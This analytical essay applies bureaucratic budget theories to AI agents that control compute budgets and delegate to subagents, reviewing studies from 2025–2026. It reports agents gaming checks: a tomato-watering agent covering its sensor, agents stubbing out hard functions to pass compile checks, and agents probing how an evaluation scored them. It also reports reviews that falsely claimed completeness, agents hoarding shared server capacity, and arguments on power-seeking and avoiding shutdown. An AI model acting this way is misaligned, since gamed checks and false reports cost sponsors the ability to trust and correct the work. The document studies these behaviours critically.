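If the unit earns one point per success and loses nothing for failures, its best choice in the table is 60 tasks with no slack. If each failure costs five points, its best choice is 30 tasks with four attempts at each. Half of its budget is then slack, and the sponsor gets about 21 fewer completed tasks. The agents have the same abilities in both cases, and they don't need to enjoy anything for either result to hold.

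The value of spare compute also depends on how an agent works. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) compares two chess programs. One looks up moves in a stored table and gains nothing from more computing time, while the other looks ahead and plays better with more. Retries also don't help an agent that makes the same mistake every time. For such agents, γ would be close to zero.

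Penalties for errors could also produce something like bureau-shaping. If a unit gains one point for a success and loses five for a failure, a task that gets a single attempt raises its expected score only if the chance of success is above five-sixths. The unit would score higher by passing riskier tasks to someone else, provided that the sponsor did not count the other party's failures against it. Dunleavy's officials shed routine tasks and keep innovative ones, but an AI-run unit might do the reverse if routine tasks are the ones it rarely gets wrong.

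### What the sponsor can find out

The sponsor of an AI-run unit can measure exactly how many tokens each bug fix used but, like Niskanen's sponsor, still doesn't know the minimum cost. A fix that used 2 million tokens might have needed only 1 million.

However, the sponsor can look for the minimum by experimenting on copies of an agent, which a legislature can't do with a bureau. Hadfield and Koh point out that researchers can run experiments on AI agents at scale and at low cost, with stakes that resemble those of real work. The company could give copies of the same agent 500,000, 1 million and 2 million tokens to fix the same bug. If they succeed equally often with 1 million and 2 million, the minimum is no more than 1 million. It could still be lower, because another model or better instructions might need fewer tokens.

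Cheap tests should reduce slack. In the earlier inspection example, a sponsor that paid 5 per inspection instead of 35 would buy all ten and leave no waste. Testing works best for tasks that recur in similar form. When a research problem is being solved for the first time, the sponsor may have nothing to compare the result with.

A rival supplier would also limit slack, and a company can often find one by trying a different developer's model. A second copy of the same model is a weaker check on slack. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent can make correlated mistakes, and by the same reasoning two copies might both use twice the tokens they need.

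The unit's bargaining power depends on whether it can propose its own budget. If the sponsor sets a monthly limit, the unit cannot make the all-or-nothing offers that Niskanen described. It is then closer to the official in Khalil and colleagues' model, whose budget is fixed and whose slack reduces output, as in the example with 120 attempts.

### Groups of agents

Dunleavy's free-rider problem doesn't necessarily arise among AI agents. If the five officials in the earlier example were agents with one shared score, each would weigh the $3,000 cost of campaigning against the whole group's expected gain of $5,000, and would campaign.

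The free-rider problem returns if the sponsor scores each agent on its own part of the work. This may be common, since Hadfield and Koh note that developers typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. They add that agents have nothing like the payments people use to reward one another for cooperating.

All three models assume fairly stable preferences. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Mazeika and colleagues in which language models made choices consistent with maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, whom they also cite, question whether language models have stable preferences at all. If rewording an instruction changes how an agent trades output against spare compute, a single pair of values for β and γ cannot describe its preferences.

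### Does almost any goal give a reason to acquire resources?

An agent might seek resources even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently "unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gave the example of a robot that cares only about chess. It would try to get more space, time, energy and matter because these would help it play, as they would help with almost any goal.

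Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. He thought Omohundro's word "drive" misleadingly suggested a psychological urge. People file tax returns without feeling an urge to, because avoiding trouble with the authorities helps them achieve most of their other aims. Similarly, an AI agent could ask for more compute because it helps the agent achieve other goals, even if the agent doesn't value a large budget for its own sake.

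Even a modest goal might lead an AI to seek extra resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue if using the resources had no drawback and it had no better use for them. This resembles an official whose output is fixed and who still wants slack.

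The argument is about resources an agent can use freely, so it supports the slack model more than the budget-maximizing model. A unit with 100 million tokens, 99 million of them already committed, has fewer to use freely than a unit with 10 million and no commitments, just as Friedman's Abe had less to spend on himself than Bernie.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers several definitions of power that make this more precise. In the simplest, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can do everything it could do from the other position and something more. Extra tokens with no conditions meet this definition, but extra tokens that come with extra tasks may not, because the tasks can rule out things the unit could have done before. A larger budget with more duties is attractive only if the additional output serves the agent's goal,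 which is what a high β represents.

An agent that seeks resources for this reason should not waste them. According to the resource balance principle in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a rational system shifts resources between uses until a little more would add the same expected utility in each. An AI-run unit would therefore use spare compute for retries only until another retry was worth no more than starting another task. Such a unit is closer to Niskanen's official who values both output and slack than to Williamson's managers, who hired people they did not need. The argument gives bureau-shaping little support, since a unit that gives up tasks and their funding usually gains no usable resources.

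Critics of the instrumental convergence argument question how much behavior it can predict. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that resources would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue them. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent that values its sponsor's instructions might similarly return tokens it could have used.

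Thorstad mainly questions the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. His doubts about such extreme power-seeking do not rule out an agent asking for twice the tokens it needs, because that takes a much weaker motive.

He also criticizes a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They considered every way of rearranging an agent's rewards among the situations it could reach, and proved that under most arrangements, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer. Being shut down leaves an agent with only one option, so under most arrangements the agent does at least as well by avoiding it.

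Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most arrangements favor going there. One could object that a sensible agent would see these states as much the same, but that objection also undermines the original argument about shutdown, because it makes the number of options a poor guide to what an agent will do.

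In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. He found a bias toward preserving those desires and toward choices that leave less to chance. The second bias might favor keeping compute in reserve for retries, but according to Tarsney, Gallow does not think agents generally have reason to seek power.

Tarsney defends part of the thesis. He accepts that money, energy and compute can count as general-purpose power, but only with "quite a bit of idealization". He also proves that one cannot rank some choices by power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

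A version of his proof with four possible outcomes shows why. The agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving the others with a sixth each. If it considers three outcomes perfect and one worthless, it should rule out the worthless one, because that guarantees a perfect outcome, while the other option gives at best a five in six chance of one. If it considers only one outcome worth having, it should raise the chance of that one, because a half is better than a third.

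An AI-run unit might have to choose between asking for compute to check for a disastrous error and asking for compute to search for a breakthrough. Knowing only that the unit has some goal is not enough to predict which it will choose. Tarsney thinks the thesis that power is useful for almost any goal predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, but a unit with a monthly token allotment is normally far from that position.

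### Can the designer remove these motives?

The people who build an AI-run unit can try to choose its goals, while a legislature has to work with the tastes its officials already have. Hadfield and Koh describe the possibility that designers could write reward functions that prevent shirking, making monitoring unnecessary. On this view, none of the three motives need arise.

Hyland and colleagues propose that designers deliberately limit agents. The limits can be hard, such as a fixed compute budget or a permission system, or softer, such as a charge for compute or a reward for stopping at a good enough answer. The proposal also covers limits on agents that assign work to others.

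A charge could work well in the example above. Suppose the unit has a fixed list of tasks, earns one point per success and loses 0.1 points per attempt. The first attempt at a task adds 0.6 to its expected successes, the second 0.24 and the third 0.096. The third attempt would earn slightly less than the 0.1-point charge, so the unit stops after two, as the sponsor wants.

If the sponsor adds the five-point penalty for failures but leaves the charge unchanged, turning a failure into a success becomes worth six points. The third attempt then adds about 0.58 points, the fourth 0.23 and the fifth 0.09. The unit makes four attempts, and half of the compute it uses is slack. The charge and the penalty both seem sensible, but together they give the unit a motive for slack, which the charge was supposed to remove.

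Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI agent's goals to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. They conclude that although AI agents are built to optimize, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Thorstad describes a tomato-watering agent that was rewarded when it saw few dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Omohundro warned that a chess robot rewarded for increasing its recorded number of wins could change the record without playing. In both examples, the reward for output is strong but tied to the wrong measure.

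A well-chosen reward can also teach the wrong goal. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value collecting keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The keys were a resource and the open chests were the output, so the agent had learned to pursue a resource for its own sake. An agent trained with scarce spare compute might likewise hoard compute when it is abundant, but the experiment did not test this.

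Thorstad doubts that such failures will become catastrophic, because many of the examples involve very simple systems, and language models understand human values much better than those systems do. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it rejected the idea of giving everyone tumors to speed up research.

This is less reassuring about budgets, because ordinary morality clearly forbids giving people tumors but does not determine whether a third attempt at a bug fix is excessive. Thorstad accepts that some poorly specified rewards may escape detection. His test also shows only what a model wrote when asked, not what it would do with a budget. Dowding and James similarly doubted that interviews revealed what British officials wanted.

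### What each model predicts

Suppose the unit's score rises with completed work, failures bring little penalty, and the sponsor grants more compute in return for more promised output. The budget-maximizing model then predicts that the unit will keep asking for more compute and spend nearly all of it on additional tasks, including some that are worth less to the sponsor than the compute they use.

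The slack model applies if spare compute improves the unit's results, costs it nothing and remains under its control. We would then expect the unit to ask for more compute per task than the work requires. If a better method halved the tokens needed, we would expect the unit to keep at least part of the saving as a reserve instead of returning it all or using it all for more output.

Bureau-shaping requires a unit that can reassign its tasks and a sponsor that blames each error on whichever agent did the work. Under those conditions, the unit should give up the tasks it is most likely to get wrong, even if losing their funding shrinks its total budget.

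## What do AI agents do with the budgets they control?

In the 2025 and 2026 studies described here, researchers tested whether AI agents ask for more computing power than their share, whether they use up their budgets, and what happens when software stops them from overspending. None of the studies distinguishes between budget-maximizing, slack-seeking and bureau-shaping, but we can still ask whether the agents' behavior looks like growth for its own sake, retained slack or neither.

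### Requests for more computing power

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran an experiment that resembles a budget round. Five agents produced images, text, video, code and speech on a shared server with a capacity of 20 teraflops, a measure of computing speed. In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8. If the requests totaled 20 or less, each agent got what it had asked for. If they totaled more, an agent that requested x got only

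x × (20 / total requests)².

An agent's score for the quality of its work rose with the computing power it got. The formula gives these amounts for a single agent:

| Request from each of the other four | Agent gets, if it requests 4 | Agent gets, if it requests 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2 |

Each agent does best by requesting 8, whatever the others do. But if all five request 8, each gets 2, when they could have had 4 each by requesting 4.

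Huang and colleagues tried three prompts, which told agents to prioritize their own quality, to prioritize avoiding overload, or to pursue both goals without ranking them. The agents overloaded the server under all three, but most severely when told to prioritize their own quality. Some kept their requests high even after reports showed how much the overload was harming everyone.

The agents' behavior looks more like budget-maximizing than slack-seeking, because they turned all their computing power into output, but it does not show that they wanted growth for its own sake. More computing power always raised the score, so an agent that cared only about the quality of its work had the same reason to ask for more. The experiment also had no minimum cost, since extra computing power was useful at every level of quality.

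The prompt that put avoiding overload first gives slightly better evidence of a pull toward resources, because the agents could have obeyed it by requesting 4 each. But they may have misjudged what the others would do. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) suggests how this can happen. Suppose ten agents share a resource with room for four. If each asks for it at random 40 percent of the time, average demand equals capacity. Language models instead tend to look for patterns in the last few rounds. If several of them notice that the resource was free twice in a row, they may all expect it to be free again and ask at once. The paper's results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

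In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, an agent sometimes took over another agent's work. A "Picker" moved items from warehouse shelves to a staging area, and a "Packer" shipped them. An agent earned 10 points for each completed operation and lost 0.1 points for each idle second. The Packer worked faster, so it often had nothing to ship. It started picking in nine of ten runs when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash controlled the agents, but never when OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did.

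The Packer earned 10 points for every item it picked, which is enough to explain why it took over its neighbor's work, although a human department that did the same might be building an empire. Huang and colleagues suggest that the switching might stop if idleness carried no penalty, but picking would still have earned the Packer points. The result also provides little evidence about slack in the form of an easy life, because the rules penalized agents for being idle.

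Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes logs from Harvard's computing cluster for July 7 to August 1, 2026. People who ran coding agents made up 19.5 percent of observed users but accounted for 55.8 percent of submitted jobs and 42.7 percent of the hours on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI work.

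These users may have had larger projects before they adopted agents, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they are a different population from the other users. The agents were also working toward goals people had given them, so heavy use does not show that the agents wanted more computing power.

In the logs, agents canceled 10.3 percent of their jobs, compared with 2.3 percent for humans, and sometimes stopped a running job soon after reading its output. This counts against hoarding, because an agent trying to hold as much capacity as possible would have little reason to cancel jobs. However, the agents usually submitted another job afterwards, so they were mostly giving up one trial to start the next.

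### Budgets that agents leave unspent

Human officials often rush to spend what is left of their budgets at the end of the year. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in agents that answer questions by searching the web. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro different search allowances on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers.

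| Searches allowed per question | Average searches made | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |

With an allowance of 100 searches, the agent left about 86 unused, although it got most of the questions wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent stopping when it had settled on an answer or could not make progress, without taking account of its remaining budget.

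They then added a tracker that showed the agent how much of its budget it had used and how much was left after each step. With the tracker, the agent answered 14.6 percent of the questions correctly when allowed 100 searches, and it kept improving as its budget grew. When allowed only 10 searches, it answered 12.8 percent correctly, about as many as the agent without the tracker did with 100.

The agent could not save its unused searches or use them for anything else, so they are not retained slack in Migué and Bélanger's sense. The tracker's effect does not show a taste for spending either, because the tracker also included an instruction to make the best use of resources, and the agent may have just been following it.

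Agents can also misjudge how much of their budget is left. *AllocBench* (2026) reports that a study by Lin and colleagues, BAGEN, found even leading models too optimistic about this. An official who wanted more money would be more likely to claim he was running short. But the models were estimating their budgets, not asking for more, and an agent that could get a larger budget by claiming to run short might answer differently.

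*R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how models divide one budget among several tasks. Models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, received sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Each set had three easy problems, two medium and one hard. The budget limited either the tokens a model could write or the actions it could take with tools, to 20 or 80 percent of what the same model used without a limit.

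For example, suppose three easy problems take 5 actions each, two medium ones take 10 each and one hard one takes 40, for a total of 75. An 80 percent budget is 60 actions. A model can solve the five easier problems with 35, but the remaining 25 are too few for the hard one. If it solves the hard one first, it has 20 actions left and can solve at most three more. With a 20 percent budget of 15 actions, it can solve the three easy problems, or use all 15 on the hard one and solve none.

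Wang and colleagues compared each model's score with the score it would have got from the best possible division of its budget, which they worked out afterwards from how the model did on each problem alone. The best division scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. This is a demanding standard, because no model could know in advance how much of the budget each problem would need.

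They also tried dividing the budget equally among the six problems. When the models had no tools and an 80 percent budget, the equal division beat three of the six main models. This comparison is also generous to the equal division, because it counted a problem as solved if any of several separate attempts had succeeded within that problem's share.

Under the tighter budget, the models' avoidable failures came mostly from spending too much on other problems, while under the looser one they came more often from stopping too early. Poor judgment explains these failures better than a taste for excess work or for leisure, because both kinds lowered the models' scores and left them with nothing they could use. Someone who saw only one kind of failure might suspect the corresponding motive.

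Models also differ greatly in how well they budget. Wang and colleagues found that two models of nearly equal general ability could differ by up to 60.6 percentage points in the share of the best possible score they achieved. If one AI-run unit wastes more than another, its agents may simply be worse at budgeting.

### What happens when software enforces a limit

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes giving each agent a contract that sets its task, tools, budget, deadline and conditions for stopping. An agent can pass parts of its budget to other agents, as long as those parts total no more than the whole. The agent's prompts include its remaining budget, and separate software halts the agent if it exceeds the budget.

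Four experiments tested the idea on two of Google's cheaper 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In the largest, one agent wrote code and another tested it and asked for changes. Agents with a contract were limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and were regularly reminded how much they had used. Agents without a contract had no token limit, got no reminders and could go through up to six rounds.

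| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Problems solved | 42 of 70 | 37 of 70 |

The contracts cut token use by 90 percent, which could suggest that the agents without contracts had a lot of slack. But the agents with contracts used only about 7 percent of their token limit on average, so the limit itself can rarely have constrained them. Most of the reduction must have come from the reminders or the lower cap on rounds, which Ye and Tan changed together.

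The agents with contracts also solved five fewer problems. The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. If the loss was real, some of the extra tokens were useful rather than slack.

Token use varied widely among runs without a contract. The standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, so a small number of very long runs probably account for much of the total. A few runs failing to stop seems a likelier explanation than a general tendency among agents to use spare tokens.

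Another of their experiments compared quick and careful settings on 50 logic puzzles. The agent solved 70 percent in the quick setting, with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86 percent in the careful setting, with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit. Ye and Tan present this as a trade-off between resources and quality. But 26 percent of the quick runs and 10 percent of the careful ones ran out of time. If those runs counted as failures, the agent solved about 95 percent of the puzzles it finished in each setting. The extra reasoning may therefore have helped very little, and a sponsor who trusted the headline figures would overestimate the minimum resources needed.

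In a third experiment, three agents researched, analyzed and reported on 50 topics. The budgets the software allocated never exceeded the total, but this shows only that the software worked. One agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the software stopped it. Such overruns are possible because the software can count the tokens used in a call to the model only after the call is finished.

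The last experiment involved 24 messages for emergencies. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own work and never submitted anything. It used up resources without gaining output or a reserve.

### The $47,000 loop

Ye and Tan describe a more expensive failure. In late 2025, they write, an engineering team ran a research system of four agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the team got a $47,000 bill.

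Their source is an article on the website TechStartups, which, according to a blog post by Goryachev, reports the account of one person, Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the same story to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent such failures, and warns that the account is partly promotional. The weekly costs that ZenML lists ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) add up to $25,658, a little over half of the claimed total. Ye and Tan's own experiment shows that loops like this happen, but the size of the bill is doubtful.

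Even if every detail is true, the loop is not evidence that the agents wanted a large budget. Suppose each message between two agents has a 90 percent chance of prompting another. An exchange lasts ten messages on average. At 99 percent it lasts 100 messages, and at 100 percent it never ends. The cost can therefore rise tenfold, or without limit, with no change in the agents' goals. Ending every exchange after 20 messages would reduce the averages to about 9, 18 and 20.

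The loop neither used the money to produce more research, as a budget-maximizer would have, nor kept some for later use, as a slack-seeker would have. Evidence of a motive would have to show that agents spend more when they benefit from spending than when they don't.

Waste can also resemble the comforts of office life. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a technology company that Evan Ratliff staffed with AI agents. The agents took 12 meetings to come up with a logo. When Ratliff asked about their weekend, one described a morning hike, and several others joined in with hiking stories. The agents were more likely imitating how people talk at work than enjoying slack, as human employees might, because they had not been hiking and got no rest from the conversation.

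### Breaking rules and chasing scores

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested how AI models behave in public office. Six models played government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three invented systems labeled communist, socialist and federal. Another model checked the transcripts for abuse of public authority for private benefit and sorted it into 14 categories, from bribery to electoral corruption.

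OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had at least one clear failure in 87.5 percent of its runs under the communist system, 30 percent under the socialist one and 75 percent under the federal one. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 40, 10 and 80 percent. Two of Alibaba's four Qwen models failed in every run. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that failed almost all the time.

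Each model had only 8 to 12 runs under each system, too few to be confident of this. GPT-5 mini's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent under the socialist system and from 47 to almost 100 percent under the communist one. The federal system also had more agents than the others, and longer transcripts offer more chances to find a failure.

The study contains almost nothing about budgets. Its definition of embezzlement includes diverting them, but it doesn't report results for separate categories. Officials can also seek a larger budget or keep slack lawfully, for example by asking for twice what their department needs or employing people with nothing to do, and this would not normally count as corruption under the study's definition. Corruption rates, whether high or low, are therefore not evidence for or against either model.

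The agents may not have committed all the abuses in the study. One example of bribery, in which fuel smugglers pay off transport officers, could be an event in the story rather than an agent's abuse of its own office.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in a July incident at OpenAI seemed to be acting mainly to understand how an evaluation scored them. This suggests that rewarding agents for output can direct their effort toward the scoring rule instead of the work it is supposed to measure. In Niskanen's terms, this behavior resembles a high β attached to the wrong measure more than a taste for slack, and it does not show that the agents sought a larger budget.

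## Is an orchestrator that hands off routine work reshaping its bureau?

An orchestrator is an AI agent that plans a task and assigns parts of it to other agents, called subagents. It keeps the planning and hands off much of the routine work, as Dunleavy expected senior officials to do. Orchestrators may do this because they favor some kinds of work over others, or only because engineers built them this way.

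### How an orchestrator works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that answers research questions using the company's Claude models. It works in five steps:

1. A lead agent reads the question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once.
2. It writes instructions for each subagent, covering the goal, the form of the answer, the tools and sources to use, and where the task ends.
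3. Three to five subagents search at the same time, each with its own context window, and report what they find.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to send out more subagents.
5. A separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

Vague instructions cause waste at the second step. When an early version of the orchestrator told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

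A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. Systems of this kind also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. In another test, token use explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. A single agent with the same token budget might therefore have closed part of the gap, but Anthropic did not report that comparison.

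In 2025 Anthropic thought most coding suited this approach less well than research, because the parts of a program depend on one another. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a very large coding project that used it. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code into Rust. He ran about 50 workflows over 11 days. In a typical workflow, one Claude agent wrote code, two others looked for faults and a fourth made corrections.

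At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. According to Bun's website, they wrote 690 million tokens and read 5.9 billion new ones, besides rereading stored text, and the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests but introduced 19 known faults, which his team later fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, and few projects have tests with more than a million separate checks, so other large projects may not go as well.

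### Dunleavy's budgets in tokens

Suppose an orchestrator controls 10 million tokens a month. It uses 1 million itself, spends the equivalent of 2 million on outside services such as paid databases, and gives 14 subagents 500,000 each. Other teams use 4 million tokens of their own on work that must follow the orchestrator's plan. Each subagent sends back a 20,000-token summary, so the orchestrator uses 280,000 of its own tokens to read them.

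The next month it uses 24 subagents but limits each summary to 5,000 tokens. Reading them now takes only 120,000 tokens.

| Budget, million tokens | What it adds | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | The orchestrator's own planning and checking | 1 | 0.84 |
| Bureau | Outside services | 3 | 2.84 |
| Program | Subagents' work | 10 | 14.84 |
| Super-program | Other teams' work | 14 | 18.84 |
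| Core as a share of program | | 10% | 5.7% |

The core budget has shrunk by 16 percent while the program budget has grown by almost half. Real systems have the same feature. In *The Harness Effect* (2026), a study of business software, subagents return only a short summary, so the orchestrator does not have to read everything they looked at. *SemaClaw* (2026) likewise explains that an orchestrator with subagents can take on more complex tasks without a proportional increase in the text it has to read.

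This orchestrator resembles a control agency in Dunleavy's classification, but its incentives differ from those of the agency's senior officials, who gain little from money that other bodies spend. An orchestrator scored on the finished product gains as much from a subagent's tokens as from its own, if they improve the result equally. A low core share therefore gives it no reason to be indifferent to a larger total budget.

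Whether subagents are separate bodies is also debatable. Unlike a Next Steps agency, a subagent often exists for a single task and works under the orchestrator's instructions, like a temporary employee. If we count subagents as the orchestrator's own staff, its core budget rises from 8 million tokens to 12.84 million, and it has hived off only the outside services.

Counting tokens can also mislead when models differ in price. If the orchestrator's tokens cost five times as much as the subagents', its 1 million tokens in the first month cost as much as 5 million of theirs. Its core share is then 36 percent of spending, compared with 10 percent of tokens.

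### What do models delegate when they have a choice?

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing collections of 100 to 519 files, with subagents neither required nor prohibited. Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. Either model could have fit all the files in its context window, so neither had to delegate. They may have delegated because they work better with less text in context, or because they learned in training to divide up large jobs.

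Claude Opus 5 seemed never to use subagents unless someone asked it to. According to a bug report that Smyth and colleagues cite, this was because Claude Code, the program the Claude models ran in, gave only Opus 5 an instruction not to use subagents unless the user requested them. Without that explanation, the behavior could look like a preference for doing its own work.

Smyth and colleagues then ran six of the models 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the rest. With subagents, the models read 87 percent of the text and reported 70 percent of the planted defects, compared with 67 percent and 50 percent without them. Models that choose to work alone on long reviews therefore probably delegate too little.

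Some of the improvement may come from the instruction rather than the subagents. Opus 5 opened every file in 39 of 100 runs when the prompt did not mention delegation, in 72 when it had to do all the work itself, and in 94 when it had to delegate. Telling it to do everything itself seems to have made it much more thorough.

Delegation worked less well for short factual questions. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models look up facts such as the release years of books and the ages of Nobel Prize winners. A single agent could search the web itself, but an orchestrator had to pass questions to subagents that could. In one version, the orchestrator could also answer from memory.

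| Average accuracy | Older facts | Facts too recent for the models to know |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Single agent without search | 53% | 1% |

Orchestrators that could choose whether to delegate did worse than the single agent in 22 of 32 comparisons. They answered 21 percent of the items from memory, and some of those answers were wrong. Dunleavy's officials would have delegated the easy questions and kept the interesting ones, whereas these orchestrators presumably kept the ones they thought they could already answer. But keeping a hard question would have meant guessing, so their choices are weak evidence of what kind of work they preferred.

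Orchestrators also sometimes delegated too much. After receiving a correct answer about a recent fact, they sent the same question out again 8.8 percent of the time. This wasted searches, but asking twice can be sensible for an orchestrator that sees only a subagent's answer and not how the subagent found it.

The length of the task may explain why the two studies differ. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that subagents tend to help when a task splits into nearly independent parts, while a single agent often handles closely connected work better. Delegation did not help in Stojanovska and colleagues' study, even though the questions were independent. But each set of questions was short, so a single agent had less to gain from sharing the reading than it would with hundreds of files.

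Models also differ in how well they delegate. *The Harness Effect* scored delegation reliability at 0.86 for the best model and between 0.42 and 0.45 for the fastest, cheapest ones. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators and found them generally worst at combining their subagents' results. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. An orchestrator that runs many subagents may therefore be managing them badly rather than trying to expand its bureau.

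### Who is responsible for mistakes?

Delegation can make it harder to tell which agent caused an error. In one question, Stojanovska and colleagues asked when *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, came out. GPT-5, the orchestrator, told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title, and the subagent correctly replied 2015. The final answer was wrong even though the subagent had followed its instructions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that subagents generally cannot see the whole task, so an orchestrator's mistakes affect all of them.

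Information also gets lost when subagents report back. When a website blocked access to a page, single agents answered about 73 percent of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54 percent for orchestrators that had to delegate. A single agent has a record of which page failed and can try another, but an orchestrator has only what its subagent includes in its report.

Results from the file reviews were more mixed. When Smyth and colleagues required subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that hid the gap or falsely claimed to be complete rose from 81 to 94 percent. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the number of misleading ones fell from 276 to 183 out of 600. Smyth and colleagues also quote documentation in which Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

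Kenneth Baker reportedly wanted a prisons agency so that he could distance himself from its failures. An orchestrator would benefit from such distance only if its subagents' errors did not count against it. In Anthropic's tests, another model graded the finished report as a whole, so the lead agent could not improve its score by passing a risky question to a subagent. Blurred responsibility therefore seems to be a side effect of delegation here rather than a reason for it.

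### Who decides how to divide the work?

In Dunleavy's model, senior officials choose which work to give up, whereas in most of these AI systems people made that choice for the orchestrator. Anthropic's early lead agents sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, so its engineers wrote limits into the prompts: one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

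Researchers have imposed stricter divisions. Gao and colleagues barred their orchestrators from using tools or answering questions themselves, and hid part of each task from them. In *MS-Eval* (2026), another test of delegation, any specific instructions from the designers about subagents override the model's own judgment.

These designs have ordinary engineering reasons. Routine searches can run on a cheaper model, as they did in Anthropic's system. *SearchSwarm* (2026) explains delegation as a response to limited context windows. When a task involves more text than one agent can handle, subagents can read it and return only the important parts. An orchestrator with no preferences would still need to hand off work in this case.

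Bun is a similar case. Sumner set up the cycle of writing, reviewing and fixing, and he separated the writers from the reviewers because he believed that a Claude agent wants its own code to be accepted. He did not test this belief, but he did see agents replace difficult functions with empty placeholders when he asked them to get the code to compile. This looks more like trying to pass the compile check than avoiding routine work, and it stopped within hours of a change to the prompt.

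Sumner's preference is the clearest in the story. He originally planned to make Bun more reliable through stricter rules for the existing code, but admitted that he didn't want to do it. He kept the design and the final decision to adopt the new version, and left the coding to Claude. In this he resembles Dunleavy's senior official more than any of the agents do. But he also spent most of the 11 days monitoring workflows, much as British permanent secretaries had more managing to do after Next Steps.

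On this evidence, orchestrators resemble bureau-shapers in structure but not in motive. Instructions, ability and task length can explain most of the differences in how much they delegate. The unprompted delegation by Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 is harder to explain, but it probably helped them finish the task, so it does not show that they prefer planning.

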